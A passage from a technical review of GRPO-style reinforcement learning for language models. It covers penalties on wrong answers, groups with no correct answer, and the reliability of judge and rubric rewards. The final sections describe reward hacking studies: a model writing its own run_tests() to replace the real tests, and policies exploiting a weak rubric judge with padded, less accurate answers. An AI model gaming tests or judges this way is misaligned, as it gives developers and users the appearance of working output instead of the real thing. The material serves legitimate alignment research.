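Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the internal states from which the network predicts the two tokens. The prediction errors e⁺ and e⁻ are vectors with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, from which the predicted probabilities are subtracted. If both answers contain the same token in the same context, both products are positive and the penalty lowers the correct answer's probability. The effect is tiny if the policy was almost certain of the token, because the prediction error is then close to zero. The penalty therefore mainly lowers the probability of shared steps that the policy is unsure about. For two different tokens in the same context, ⟨e⁺, e⁻⟩ equals S − π_v − π_y, which gives the squeezing formula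 again.

GRPO also rewards the shared steps when they appear in correct answers. If all eight answers begin with the same step, the advantages on that step sum to zero, so it gains nothing. A correct answer can lose likelihood if it shares its opening with enough wrong ones. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. An opening shared by one correct answer and five wrong ones then gets a total of −1.15.

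Such a loss isn't necessarily harmful. That opening led to a correct answer once in six attempts and the other once in two, so the policy should probably use the first one less. The likelihood of correct answers already sampled is therefore an imperfect guide to the success rate.

Deng and colleagues' accuracy results also suggest that penalties help. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained without penalties averaged 39.8 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 41.1 per cent with GRPO. Removing the penalties made the sampled correct answers more likely but lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. About half of that difference comes from one AIME problem, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the good results of training on penalties alone.

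### Softer penalties on shared steps

Deng and colleagues weaken some of the penalties instead of removing them all. Their method, NTHR (Negative Token Hidden Reward), scores each token of a wrong answer by adding up ⟨e⁺, e⁻⟩ ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ over the tokens of the correct answers in the group. A high score means penalising the token would make the correct answers less likely. NTHR reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the question about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

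In the single-update test, NTHR raised the likelihood of correct answers on every question. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped much less. In full training runs, NTHR beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons using models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain depends on only five extra problems out of 40 on one benchmark.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use the internal states alone. For each prompt, they find the 64 main directions in which the internal states of the correct answers vary. They then measure how much of each wrong token's state x lies outside those directions:

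R = ‖(I − P)x‖² / d

P is the projection onto the 64 directions and d is the number of coordinates. In two dimensions, if the correct answers varied only along the first axis, a wrong token with state (3, 1) would have R = 0.5 and one with state (1, 3) would have R = 4.5. ResRL applies the full penalty where R is large and a reduced penalty where R is small. Like Weighted-REINFORCE, it gives correct answers a tenth of their usual weight.

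The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

Lin and colleagues report that ResRL scored 4.9 points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE with the 4-billion-parameter model, a relative gain of 9.4 per cent. The gain varies between benchmarks, and on AIME 2024 the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower with ResRL (50.8 per cent) than with Weighted-REINFORCE (55.4 per cent).

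ResRL may penalise a decisive error too lightly. Suppose a correct and a wrong program are identical until one writes `/` and the other `//`. The network is in the same internal state when it makes either choice, so R, and therefore the penalty, should be small. NTHR avoids this weakness because it also compares the prediction errors, which differ between the two operators. ResRL's good results suggest either that such cases are uncommon or that penalising the steps after the error is often enough.

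### Collapse in search agents

Shared steps are especially common when agents use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions with a search engine, a setting in which GRPO training often breaks down. In one run, the likelihood of correct answers hardly changed at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed.

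When the single-update test was repeated with a 3-billion-parameter model, correct answers lost likelihood between steps 120 and 140 on more than half of the questions tested. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, so GRPO was penalising good searches for later mistakes. The search results worsened the drop in likelihood because the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after unfamiliar text, which increases the prediction errors in the formula.

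Their remedy, LLDS, adds a loss when an action becomes less likely and applies it only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over plain GRPO by 45.2 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains over an unstable method, so much of the benefit may come from keeping training stable. The results also do not prove that overlap caused the collapse, because LLDS limits how fast the policy can change as well.

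In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) dispute both the cause and the remedy. If an action adds r to the risk of failure and the policy chooses it with probability q, its average contribution to the update is −q(1 − q)r, which is negative, so GRPO should discourage the action. They also argue that when the choice is between one good action and two flawed ones, squeezing cannot stop the good action from becoming more likely relative to the flawed ones.

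That second claim is too strong. In the example based on Huang and colleagues' work, a near miss with probability 0.8 gained on a perfect program with probability 0.1. The same calculation applies if the near miss is an action that leads to success 90 per cent of the time. Under the exact policy gradient, the good action is certain to gain on a flawed one only if it is already at least as likely.

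Liu and colleagues argue that rewards, as well as penalties, can strengthen bad actions. Successive prompts in an agent task are nearly identical, so rewarding a good action in one situation can make a bad action more likely in a similar one. The correction to a bad action with probability q is q(1 − q)r, which is largest at q = 0.5 and falls by almost two thirds by q = 0.9, so a bad action becomes harder to correct once it is common. In their agent tasks, softening penalties on selected tokens, as NTHR does, reduced performance because those tokens carried the agent's reasoning. Their alternative is to also train the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that its internal states for the two become more distinct.

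### The few wrong outputs in a group

*ANCORA* identifies a problem that doesn't depend on overlap. Suppose a prompt has M = 256 equally likely outputs and only one is correct. If the trainer could list every output, the update would put a weight of 1/256 on each of the 255 wrong ones. With a sampled group of eight that includes one success, the update instead puts a weight of 1/8 on each of the seven wrong outputs in the group, which is 32 times as much, and doesn't penalize the other 248.

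The total penalty is about right, at 7/8 instead of 255/256, and the excess averages out over many such groups. But such groups are rare. At this success rate, it would take about 1,200 groups for each wrong output to appear alongside a success once on average. Until then, the policy mostly learns to avoid the errors it sampled. The paper presents this as noise in the update and does not claim to prove that training must collapse.

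The redistribution is also inefficient in this example. With equal probabilities, S equals π_y, so there is no squeezing and every other output gains equally. The single correct output receives only 1/255 of the probability that a penalised output loses, so nearly all of its increase has to come from the reward for the success.

Real policies rarely spread their errors so evenly. If a few bugs account for most failures, seven samples will usually include some of those bugs, and the ideal update would also concentrate its penalties on them. *ANCORA* presents its argument as the mechanism behind lazy likelihood displacement, but it describes Deng and colleagues' groups as containing only failures, when they also contained correct answers. Sampling noise alone also doesn't explain why nearly correct answers did the most damage.

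Penalties also shift some probability to correct outputs outside the sampled group, but Plyusov and colleagues show that this may not make up for the probability those outputs lose to the sampled correct ones.

### Lighter penalties when success is rare

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, start from the number of penalties. In a group of N rollouts, a rollout has a positive advantage if it succeeds and at least one other fails. It has a negative advantage if it fails and at least one other succeeds. The probabilities are

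p₊ = p(1 − pᴺ⁻¹)

p₋ = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹)

In groups of N = 8 rollouts, penalties outnumber rewards by 4.7 to 1 at a success rate of p = 0.1 and by 6.7 to 1 at p = 0.01. The ratio approaches N − 1, or 7, as success becomes rarer, because nearly every group that gives an update has only one success.

Sana and colleagues argue that this lets failures dominate the update. But the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the failures outnumber the success without having more total weight. Weakening the penalties therefore gives the success more weight than all the failures combined.

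Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO) multiplies every negative advantage by α, a number between 0 and 1. It also divides each answer's loss by the average answer length instead of that answer's own length. An adaptive version sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, but never below 0.4, so the penalties grow stronger as the policy improves.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find faults in mobile networks from measurements, after some supervised training on the task.

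| Training | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, α = 0 (no penalties) | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| HPO, α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, α = 1 (full penalties) | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive HPO | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Without penalties, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in a few words. Full penalties were barely better, and moderate penalties worked best.

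This advice is the opposite of Weighted-REINFORCE's, which is to weaken the rewards and keep the penalties. The models' success rates may explain some of the difference, since the model in the main Weighted-REINFORCE experiment already solved most of its problems, while Sana and colleagues chose models that succeeded much less than half the time. But their hardest test gives little support to lighter penalties. On arithmetic puzzles with four numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward after 200 steps was 0.17 with adaptive HPO and 0.19 with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, it was 0.23 with adaptive HPO and 0.20 with GRPO.

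### When penalties help, and how to test it

A penalty is most likely to help when it targets an error the policy often makes, the next most likely outputs are good, and the error differs from the correct answer at the point where the policy was unsure. It is riskier when the error is rare and the policy's most likely output is also wrong, or when the wrong answer consists mostly of good steps that the policy is unsure about. The explanations overlap in practice, but an experimenter could distinguish them by changing one factor at a time.

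| Explanation | Greatest harm when | Harm should shrink with |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | The penalised output is unlikely and the favourite is wrong | Penalties on likelier errors |
| Shared steps | Right and wrong answers share uncertain steps | Penalties only where the answers differ |
| Sampling noise | Errors are varied and groups are small | More rollouts per prompt |
| Too many penalties | Success is rare | Lighter penalties on all wrong answers |

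Deng and colleagues' single-update test is a good starting point. For each prompt, an experimenter could choose wrong answers that are likely or unlikely under the policy and that share many or few steps with a correct answer, then give every combination the same total penalty. Repeating the test with 8 and 64 rollouts would show how much of the harm comes from sampling noise, and varying α would test the effect of lighter penalties.

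Experiments should measure the success rate on fresh outputs and the share of each kind of error. Measuring only the likelihood of the original correct answers is not enough, because it can fall while the success rate rises. A short task on which a program can list every possible error, as in Krestnikov's experiment, would show exactly where the probability went. Some runs should continue for several hundred steps, because the search agents' rewards were still rising long after the likelihood of their correct answers had begun to fall.

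## Whether a batch with no correct answer can teach anything

GRPO's penalties, light or heavy, disappear when every attempt at a prompt fails. In the earlier example of eight median programs, if the one that passed instead returned a wrong value for even-length lists, as three others already do, every advantage would be 0. The trainer would have run eight rollouts without changing the policy.

Groups with no correct answer are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 rollouts per prompt. Nearly 45 per cent of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35 per cent still did at the end. These groups come from the hardest prompts, where the policy has the most to learn, so Feng and colleagues consider dropping them wasteful. DAPO discards them and NOPO gives them zero weight, because they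 don't show which answers should become more likely.

Four methods give the eight programs non-zero advantages. NGRPO adds an imagined perfect answer to the group, LENS penalises confident mistakes more heavily, RL-ZVP varies the penalty from token to token, and SGPO uses a judge to find how far each attempt got before its first mistake. The table applies their formulas to the example, with made-up inputs for the last three.

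| Method | Source of its information | Do not parse (2) | Crash on an empty list (2) | Wrong for even-length lists (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NGRPO | Assumption that a perfect answer exists | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| LENS | The policy's confidence in each program | +0.005 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| RL-ZVP | The policy's uncertainty at each token | 0 to −0.20 | 0 to −0.20 | 0 to −0.20 |
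| SGPO | A judge with a reference solution | −0.66 | −1.29 | +0.98 |

### An imagined perfect answer

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes the group's mean and standard deviation as if it contained one more output with the maximum reward. With eight failures and one imagined success, the mean is 1/9 and the standard deviation is about 0.314, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.111/0.314, or about −0.35. The imagined program would have an advantage of +2.83, but it has no text, so the update can't make it more likely. All eight real programs get the same penalty, whatever is wrong with them.

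A uniform penalty still carries a little information, because penalizing failures pushes the policy slightly towards success on average. This push is about a ninth of the push from a group with one success when the success rate p is 0.1, and about a hundredth when p is 0.01. At p = 0.01, it is much smaller than the noise from the individual failures.

The penalty is thus most informative when the policy could have solved the prompt but was unlucky. More sampling also works best on those prompts. If the policy cannot solve a prompt at all, the penalty can only help by improving its answers to other prompts. A penalty for missing brackets, for example, might make programs for every task more likely to parse.

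The imagined answer also changes groups that contain a success. With one success in eight, the success's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87 and each failure's from −0.38 to −0.53. To keep these stronger penalties from destabilising training, NGRPO stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen by 16 per cent in an update, but lets a rewarded token's probability rise by up to 24 per cent. Nan and colleagues also show that a run with Weighted-REINFORCE's fixed penalties collapsed, and they attribute the collapse to penalising all-fail groups without normalising the advantages.

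### Larger penalties for confident mistakes

LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples) starts from the task of predicting whether an answer is correct. Feng and colleagues imagine an ideal policy that divides its probability equally among the correct answers. If a prompt has m correct answers, each has a probability of D = 1/m under that policy, and every wrong answer has a probability of 0. Dividing by D turns these probabilities into 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. They therefore treat π/D, where π is the real policy's probability of an answer, as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. They fit this estimate to the verifier's results by maximum likelihood. For one answer with correctness reward r, the log-likelihood is

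r log(π/D) + (1 − r) log(1 − π/D)

and its gradient is

[ r − (1 − r) π/(D − π) ] ∇ log π

A correct answer has a weight of 1, as in the plain policy gradient. A wrong answer with probability π has a weight of −π/(D − π) instead of 0. With D = 0.5, that weight is −0.25 when π is 0.1 and −4 when π is 0.4.

The practical method departs from this derivation. The probability of a long output is so small that its penalty would vanish, so LENS uses the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities instead. In an all-fail group, D is unknown, so LENS sets it to twice the highest of these means. It then divides the penalties by the group size, subtracts their average and multiplies the result by 0.25. The table assumes means of 0.80 for the programs that don't parse, 0.95 for those that crash and 0.90 for the rest.

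The derivation penalises every wrong answer, but because LENS subtracts the average, it makes the less confident ones more likely. In the example, it reinforces the two programs that do not parse, only because they had the lowest confidence. Confidence can identify a habitual error, and penalising likely errors carries less risk of squeezing, but confidence doesn't show which program is closest to working. The updates are also weak. With eight rollouts, no advantage in an all-fail group can be larger than 0.03, which is less than a tenth of GRPO's penalty for a failure in a group with one success.

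### Penalties that depend on uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use the entropy Hₜ of the policy's choice at each token. In an all-fail group, RL-ZVP gives token t the advantage

Aₜ = −α (H_max − Hₜ)

where H_max is the highest entropy in that output and α is 0.1. The most uncertain token gets no penalty. Le and colleagues argue that such tokens often begin a line of reasoning, which the policy should remain free to try again. In groups with only correct answers, the advantage is αHₜ, so uncertain tokens get the largest reward.

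Suppose that in a program that computes a median, the entropy is 2.0 where the policy chooses what to write after sorting the list, 0.7 at the operator in the last line and 0.01 at a closing bracket. The respective advantages are 0, −0.13 and −0.20. The bracket is correct but gets the largest penalty. This does little harm, because a penalty hardly changes a token's probability when it is close to 1. The penalties mostly affect moderately uncertain tokens, whether or not those tokens caused the failure.

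### A judge that finds the first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, bring in evidence from outside the policy, as SDPO does with error messages. A judge model reads each failed attempt next to a reference solution and finds the first wrong step. If s is the share of steps before that error, the reward is

1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5)))

Ordinary GRPO then computes the advantages from these rewards. Suppose each median program has five steps: check for an empty list, sort, find the middle position, handle odd lengths and handle even lengths. Four programs go wrong only at the last step, so s = 0.8 and their reward is 0.95. The two that don't parse are missing a bracket in the third step, so their reward is 0.27. The two that crash lack the empty-list check, so s = 0 and their reward is 0.007.

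The judge gives the programs different scores, but the position of an error does not always show how serious it is. A program that lacks only the check for an empty list gets the lowest score, although one added line would fix it. SGPO also reinforces every step of a near miss, including the wrong last one.

Chen and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a two-step problem with groups of two attempts. Let a be the probability of getting the first step right, and b the probability of then getting the second right. An attempt with only the first step right earns half credit. The average push towards the correct choice at each step is proportional to the following.

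| Reward | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | a(1 − a)b | ab(1 − b) |
| Half credit (SGPO) | a(1 − a) | a²b(1 − b) |

With a = b = 0.1, half credit makes the model learn the first step ten times as fast and the second a tenth as fast. Learning of the second step slows because a half-right attempt often scores higher than a wholly wrong one, so the update reinforces its mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that when a and b both start at 0.5, half credit gives a higher success rate after every update. Their proof assumes an accurate judge and uses its rewards in every group, but their experiments use them only in all-fail groups.

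### How much all-fail groups contribute

Several of these methods also change how the policy learns from other groups, so their overall lead over GRPO overstates the gain from all-fail groups. The table shows that gain separately. NGRPO's scores summarise pass@k for k from 1 to 256, and the others are average accuracies in per cent. SGPO changes nothing outside all-fail groups, so its middle column gives GRPO's score.

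| Method, model and test | GRPO | Method without all-fail groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| NGRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 86.1 |
| LENS, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 56.9 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| RL-ZVP, Qwen3-1.7B, three benchmarks | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| SGPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, nine benchmarks | 63.7 | 63.7 | 64.9 |

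Training on groups with no correct answer improves scores in every comparison, but only by 0.7 to 2.2 points, and the LENS result comes from a single training run. Most of NGRPO's gain comes from groups with at least one correct answer.

RL-ZVP's gain over GRPO depends on how the method is set up. When Le and colleagues added all-fail groups to GRPO but left out all-correct ones, accuracy was 47.3 per cent, only half a point above GRPO. Replacing the entropy weights with plain advantages of +1 and −1 gave 46.9 per cent. Le and colleagues conclude that the weights are essential, but the plain advantages were also much larger than the weighted ones, which could explain the difference. Halving α to 0.05 removed the gain, and raising it to 0.3 put the model a point below GRPO.

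Chen and colleagues also trained two models only on all-fail groups, using a fixed set of rollouts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 64.2 to 69.5 per cent on AMC 2023 and from 17.1 to 20.4 per cent on AIME 2024, but fell from 83.6 to 83.0 per cent on MATH-500. A model can therefore learn something from failures graded by an outside judge, even without a correct answer to compare them with.

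Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are uneven. After ordinary training with SGPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.6 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 28.3 with GRPO and 27.9 before training. They found that the judge helps most when a failed solution is largely correct and least when the solution goes wrong near the start. Policies that rarely succeed may produce many solutions with such early errors.

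### All-fail groups as an anchor

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, finds a use for all-fail groups that involves no judgement of the failures. The method, TPO, calculates what share of the group's total probability each output should have and trains the policy to match those shares. If pᵢ is an output's current share and uᵢ its normalised reward, its target share is

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(uᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(uⱼ)

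When every output fails, every uᵢ is 0 and the target equals the current shares, so the first pass over the group gives no update. But TPO can make several passes over each batch, and by the second pass, updates from other prompts have changed the shared parameters. Suppose each median program began with a share of 0.125 and one has drifted to 0.2. The gradient now pushes that share back toward 0.125. The failed group therefore limits the side effects of other prompts' updates on a prompt for which the batch gave no useful information.

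Kaddour tested how much this anchor helps under GRPO, which in these experiments had a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the batch. A small transformer learned to reverse sequences of eight binary symbols, with 32 rollouts per prompt and four passes over each batch. At the start, about 90 per cent of groups contained no success. Removing every group with identical rewards from the loss raised GRPO's final error from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent.

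This is evidence against simply masking such groups, but it is not evidence that the policy learned from its mistakes, because masking also removed the KL penalty on those prompts and the groups in which every answer was correct. If a trainer makes one pass over each batch and uses no KL penalty, masking would not remove any such constraint on the policy.

### The price of more sampling

NGRPO, LENS and RL-ZVP need no extra rollouts, so even a small gain is worth having if training stays stable. It is harder to tell whether they work better than sampling more. Le and colleagues make the most direct comparison, using dynamic sampling, which replaces uninformative groups with new ones. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

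| Training | Rollouts | Updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9 |
| Dynamic sampling, smaller budget | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1 |
| Dynamic sampling, larger budget | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6 |
| RL-ZVP | 541,000 | 1,056 | 55.1 |

The smaller budget is a poor test of dynamic sampling. The policy initially solved only about 2 per cent of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling used up its rollouts after 32 updates by filling each large batch with mixed groups. Smaller batches would have allowed more updates. The larger budget is fairer, and there RL-ZVP beat dynamic sampling with less than a fifth of the rollouts. But dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO in that comparison, so the result is weak evidence about what extra sampling can do. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RL-ZVP led dynamic sampling by only one point, 33.9 to 32.9 per cent, although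 dynamic sampling used about 2.5 times the rollouts.

Dynamic sampling also spends its extra rollouts on other prompts rather than on more attempts at the failed ones. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) increased the attempts per prompt, but only from 8 to 10. This raised GRPO's average accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model from 18.1 to 19.1 per cent. Their own method, which penalises tokens in all-fail groups according to how far the policy has moved from a reference model, reached 22.9 per cent with eight attempts. It also changes the updates from mixed groups, so the higher accuracy cannot be attributed to the all-fail groups alone.

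A larger increase in rollouts can help much more. In Kaddour's sequence task, going from 8 to 32 rollouts cut GRPO's error from 19.8 to 4.4 per cent. Another option is to vary the attempts. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this by adjusting the sampling temperature for prompts that no longer produce a signal.

Feng and colleagues compare LENS only with GRPO. Nan and colleagues include DAPO in their comparison but do not report how many rollouts each method used. Chen and colleagues also compare SGPO's main training runs only with GRPO, although SGPO requires a judge and reference solutions. They estimate that the judge adds at most 2.5 per cent to total training time, since they use it for only the first three of 12 passes through the data. That estimate excludes the computing power needed to run the judge, one version of which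 has 235 billion parameters. Some of the failures the judge graded were mostly correct solutions cut off at 8,192 tokens, which might have succeeded with a longer limit. The reference solutions could also have been used as hints, as in RGPO.

The evidence so far does not show that any of these methods beats a well-chosen increase in sampling. A fair test would take the prompts where all eight attempts failed, give GRPO 32 or 64 more attempts at each, and match total compute, including the judge's. It should report results separately by the prompts' success rates. More attempts will probably work better where the policy succeeds one time in ten. Where it almost never succeeds, they will mostly produce more failures, and an outside judge has a better chance of helping.

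## Whether richer scores hold up under training

An outside judge can rank failures that a correctness reward scores the same, but every judge makes mistakes. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including outputs the judge overrates, and each extra score adds another way for outputs to be overrated. A plain correctness reward can also overrate outputs, because a program can pass its tests without solving the task.

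### Partial credit for passing tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared pass-or-fail rewards with partial credit on a task that allowed cheating. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test them, `run_tests()`. If the model's code defined its own `run_tests()`, that function replaced the real tests. The pass-or-fail reward gave 3 points for passing every test, and the partial-credit reward gave 3 points multiplied by the share of tests passed. Both added 0.5 points for code that compiled.

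With partial credit, cheating took hold slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final amount of cheating was almost the same. Wong and colleagues attribute the small delay to the first cheating programs getting lower advantages. Suppose one of the eight median programs cheats by replacing the tests, two do not parse, and five honestly pass two of three tests. Ignoring the points for compiling, the cheating program has an advantage of +2.65 under the pass-or-fail reward and +1.39 with partial credit, because the honest programs' partial scores raise the group's mean. It still has the highest score in the group, so GRPO reinforces it under both rewards.

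Partial credit did no extra harm here, but it came from the same tests as the pass-or-fail reward. Rubric and step scores usually come from a model that makes its own errors.

### Errors in applying a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rising rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit a fault that matters.

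They measured the judge's errors by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and changing only the judge. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched on about 92 per cent in both subjects. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. The table shows the share of these, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

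| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the HealthBench score ended at 31.6 per cent. Larger policies exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much. For models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that were wrong also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

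Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But criteria whose verdict has just changed are often borderline, so the judge would get some of the new credits wrong even if the policy weren't exploiting it. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation than the flat rate under GPT-OSS-120B.

The 53,447 wrong credits had three main causes, which were about equally common. The judge accepted part of a requirement that had several parts, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related statement in place of the specific one required. As an example of the first, a criterion might require an answer to recommend an ambulance and explain why, and the judge might credit an answer that gives no reason. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the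 same proportions for both.

Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric C in its prompt, then compute how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, it came closest to zero at the checkpoint with the best panel score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter one. The training judge's own score peaked much later, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

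### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

A high error rate sometimes does less damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (April 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. With a chosen probability, they inverted every test result in a group, turning passes into failures and failures into passes.

With correct results, the model reached an average test score of 89.0 per cent on 90 other problems. Inverting up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, and 30 per cent lowered it by 2.0 points. At 40 per cent, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

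The mathematics explains why so much noise did so little harm. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability ρ, the average advantage is

(1 − ρ)A + ρ(−A) = (1 − 2ρ)A

At ρ = 0.2 the average still points in the right direction and is 60 per cent of its original size, but at ρ = 0.5 it is zero.

This kind of noise is unusually mild when success is rare. Inverting every result in an all-fail group makes it all-correct, and neither kind of group gives an update. If a verifier instead inverted each rollout's result independently with probability 0.1, an all-fail group of eight would have a 57 per cent chance of containing a false success, which GRPO would reinforce. On a prompt with a true success rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the accepted outputs would be correct. Plesner and colleagues tested independent inversions at that rate and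 got a best score of 86.4 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent when whole groups were inverted. However, their model already scored 48.7 per cent before training, so success was frequent in this test too.

A more important limit of the design is that the researchers drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. A real verifier with a blind spot rewards the same trick every time. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on only 17 per cent of medical criteria, and random inversions at that rate did little harm, yet the policy increasingly exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but an error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up under training.

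Plesner and colleagues studied more realistic errors by replacing the tests with a judge model that predicted their results. The best score was 90.0 per cent with real tests, 87.1 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter one. These scores come from single runs, and the two judges differed in how often they erred and in what they got wrong.

### Faults that the rubric omits

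Even an error-free judge can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel medical answers from the untrained model and from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

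| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long. The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6 per cent concerned errors and other unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

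Better judges discourage false statements only if the rubric penalises them. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20 per cent chance of meeting another 1-point criterion and a 10 per cent chance of being false. If no criterion covers false statements, the sentence raises the expected score by 0.2 points, however good the judge is. If the rubric subtracts v points for a false statement and the judge catches half of them, the expected change is 0.2 − 0.05v, so adding the sentence lowers the expected score only when v is above 4. With a judge that catches every false statement, the threshold is 2.

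The policy also has to answer without seeing the rubric, and a long answer covers more of what the rubric might contain. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 75 per cent of the available points from the panel. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never earned more than 38 per cent.

Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. The drop was 0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science. But each setting had only one training run, and the rubrics' emphasis is only correlated with the longer answers.

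On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder pattern there to HealthBench's larger share of criteria about unwanted content, 22.5 per cent. That share cannot explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the policy never trained on those criteria and the panel did not see them when rating.

### Criteria that count only together

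*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) instead attributed the problem to adding up the criteria. A policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, a policy trained on a summed rubric wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

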